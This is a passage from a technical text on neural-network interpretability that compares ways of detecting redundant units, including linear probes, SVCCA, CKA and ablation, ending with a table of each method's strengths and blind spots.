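The redundancy decreased as the layer got narrower. A version of ResNet50 with only eight units in this layer needed more than 90% of them. Discarding units mainly reduced accuracy on a few classes, so some features can be lost completely even when average accuracy stays close to the original.

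These tests are easier to pass than those of Doimo and colleagues, who silenced units without retraining anything. A new probe can learn new weights for the remaining units, while the network's next layer keeps its old weights.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) later found something similar in a language model. It ranked all 352,256 units in the fully connected layers of Llama2-7B by how well they indicated a language skill, then trained probes on groups of 64 units. Accuracy on six tasks declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked group did better than guessing. The paper concludes that units can substitute for one another as indicators of a skill. But the ranking covers the whole model, so many of these units may just respond to information passed on by earlier layers.

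### Comparing two layers with SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, in *SVCCA* (2017), used the SVD to compare representations in different layers or networks. The name is short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It starts with two activation matrices, G and H, recorded on the same inputs:

1. Use the SVD to keep the strongest directions in each matrix, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance.
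2. Find the weighted sum of the directions in G and the weighted sum of those in H that have the highest possible correlation.
3. Find the next most correlated pair, with each sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own matrix, and continue until one matrix runs out of directions.
4. Average the correlations.

Steps 2 and 3 are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which treats weak directions the same as strong ones, so the SVD comes first. The SVD also reduces the risk of perfect correlations that arise by chance. Two unrelated layers of 512 units, recorded on 600 inputs, would normally have at least 425 perfectly correlated pairs of directions, because 600 inputs are too few to keep the two sets of directions separate.

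Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and compared the corresponding layers. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, keeping only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest preserved nearly all of the accuracy without retraining. Keeping random units instead gave much lower accuracy. The directions were also spread over many units. Keeping the 100 units most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions themselves.

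They also compared each layer during training with its final version and found that layers near the input generally settled first. SVCCA is best suited to such comparisons because it doesn't require units in the two networks to correspond one to one.

SVCCA is much less useful for finding repeats within a layer. Let p and q be uncorrelated units of equal strength, and compare a layer containing p and q with one containing p, p and q. The SVD finds two directions in each layer, and both correlations between the layers are 1. SVCCA therefore rates the layers as identical, although only the second has a copy. Many copies of p can also cause a share-of-variance rule to discard q in the SVD step.

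Projection-weighted CCA, a later variant, gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Nanda and colleagues used alongside their probes, takes a different approach and measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar to each other. With centred activations, its linear version is

CKA = ‖GᵀH‖² / (‖GᵀG‖ · ‖HᵀH‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Copies do affect this measure. Comparing p and q with p, p and q gives 0.95, and with ten copies of p it gives 0.77. But a value of 0.77 could just as well come from two layers that compute partly different features.

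You can turn any of these measures into a test for repeats by comparing two groups of units from the same layer. Nanda and colleagues found a CKA of about 0.8 between two random groups that each contained 20% of ResNet50's units. A high value suggests that the groups carry much the same information, but a low value doesn't rule out copies. For example, if a layer has two copies each of p and q, the similarity is zero when one group contains both copies of p and the other contains both copies of q.

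### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | How copies distort it | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of activations | Recorded activations | Linear dependencies within a layer | They inflate their feature's share of the variance, but each exact copy still adds one zero | Probes for meaning, joint ablation for use |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients for a chosen output | Units that the output is sensitive to | They split the credit according to their outgoing weights | Adding up the signed scores of copies that the SVD check finds |
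| Shapley values | Many runs with different units missing | Each unit's average contribution | They share credit and can take some from other features | Treating each group of copies as one unit |
| Ablation of single units | One run per unit | Units that the network can't do without | Each copy can look useless or essential | Deleting the whole group |
| Joint ablation | A list of groups to test | Groups that the network can't do without | A copy outside the group can hide the effect | The SVD check within a layer, attribution across layers |
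| Linear probe | Labeled inputs | Information that a weighted sum can read | Ridge splits the weight, while the lasso may pick one copy | Repeated erasure, then a test of the network's performance |
| SVCCA | Two layers' activations on the same inputs | Directions that the layers share | It mostly ignores them | An SVD of each layer separately |
| CKA | Two layers' activations on the same inputs | Similar relationships between inputs | They give their feature more weight | Merging copies before the comparison |
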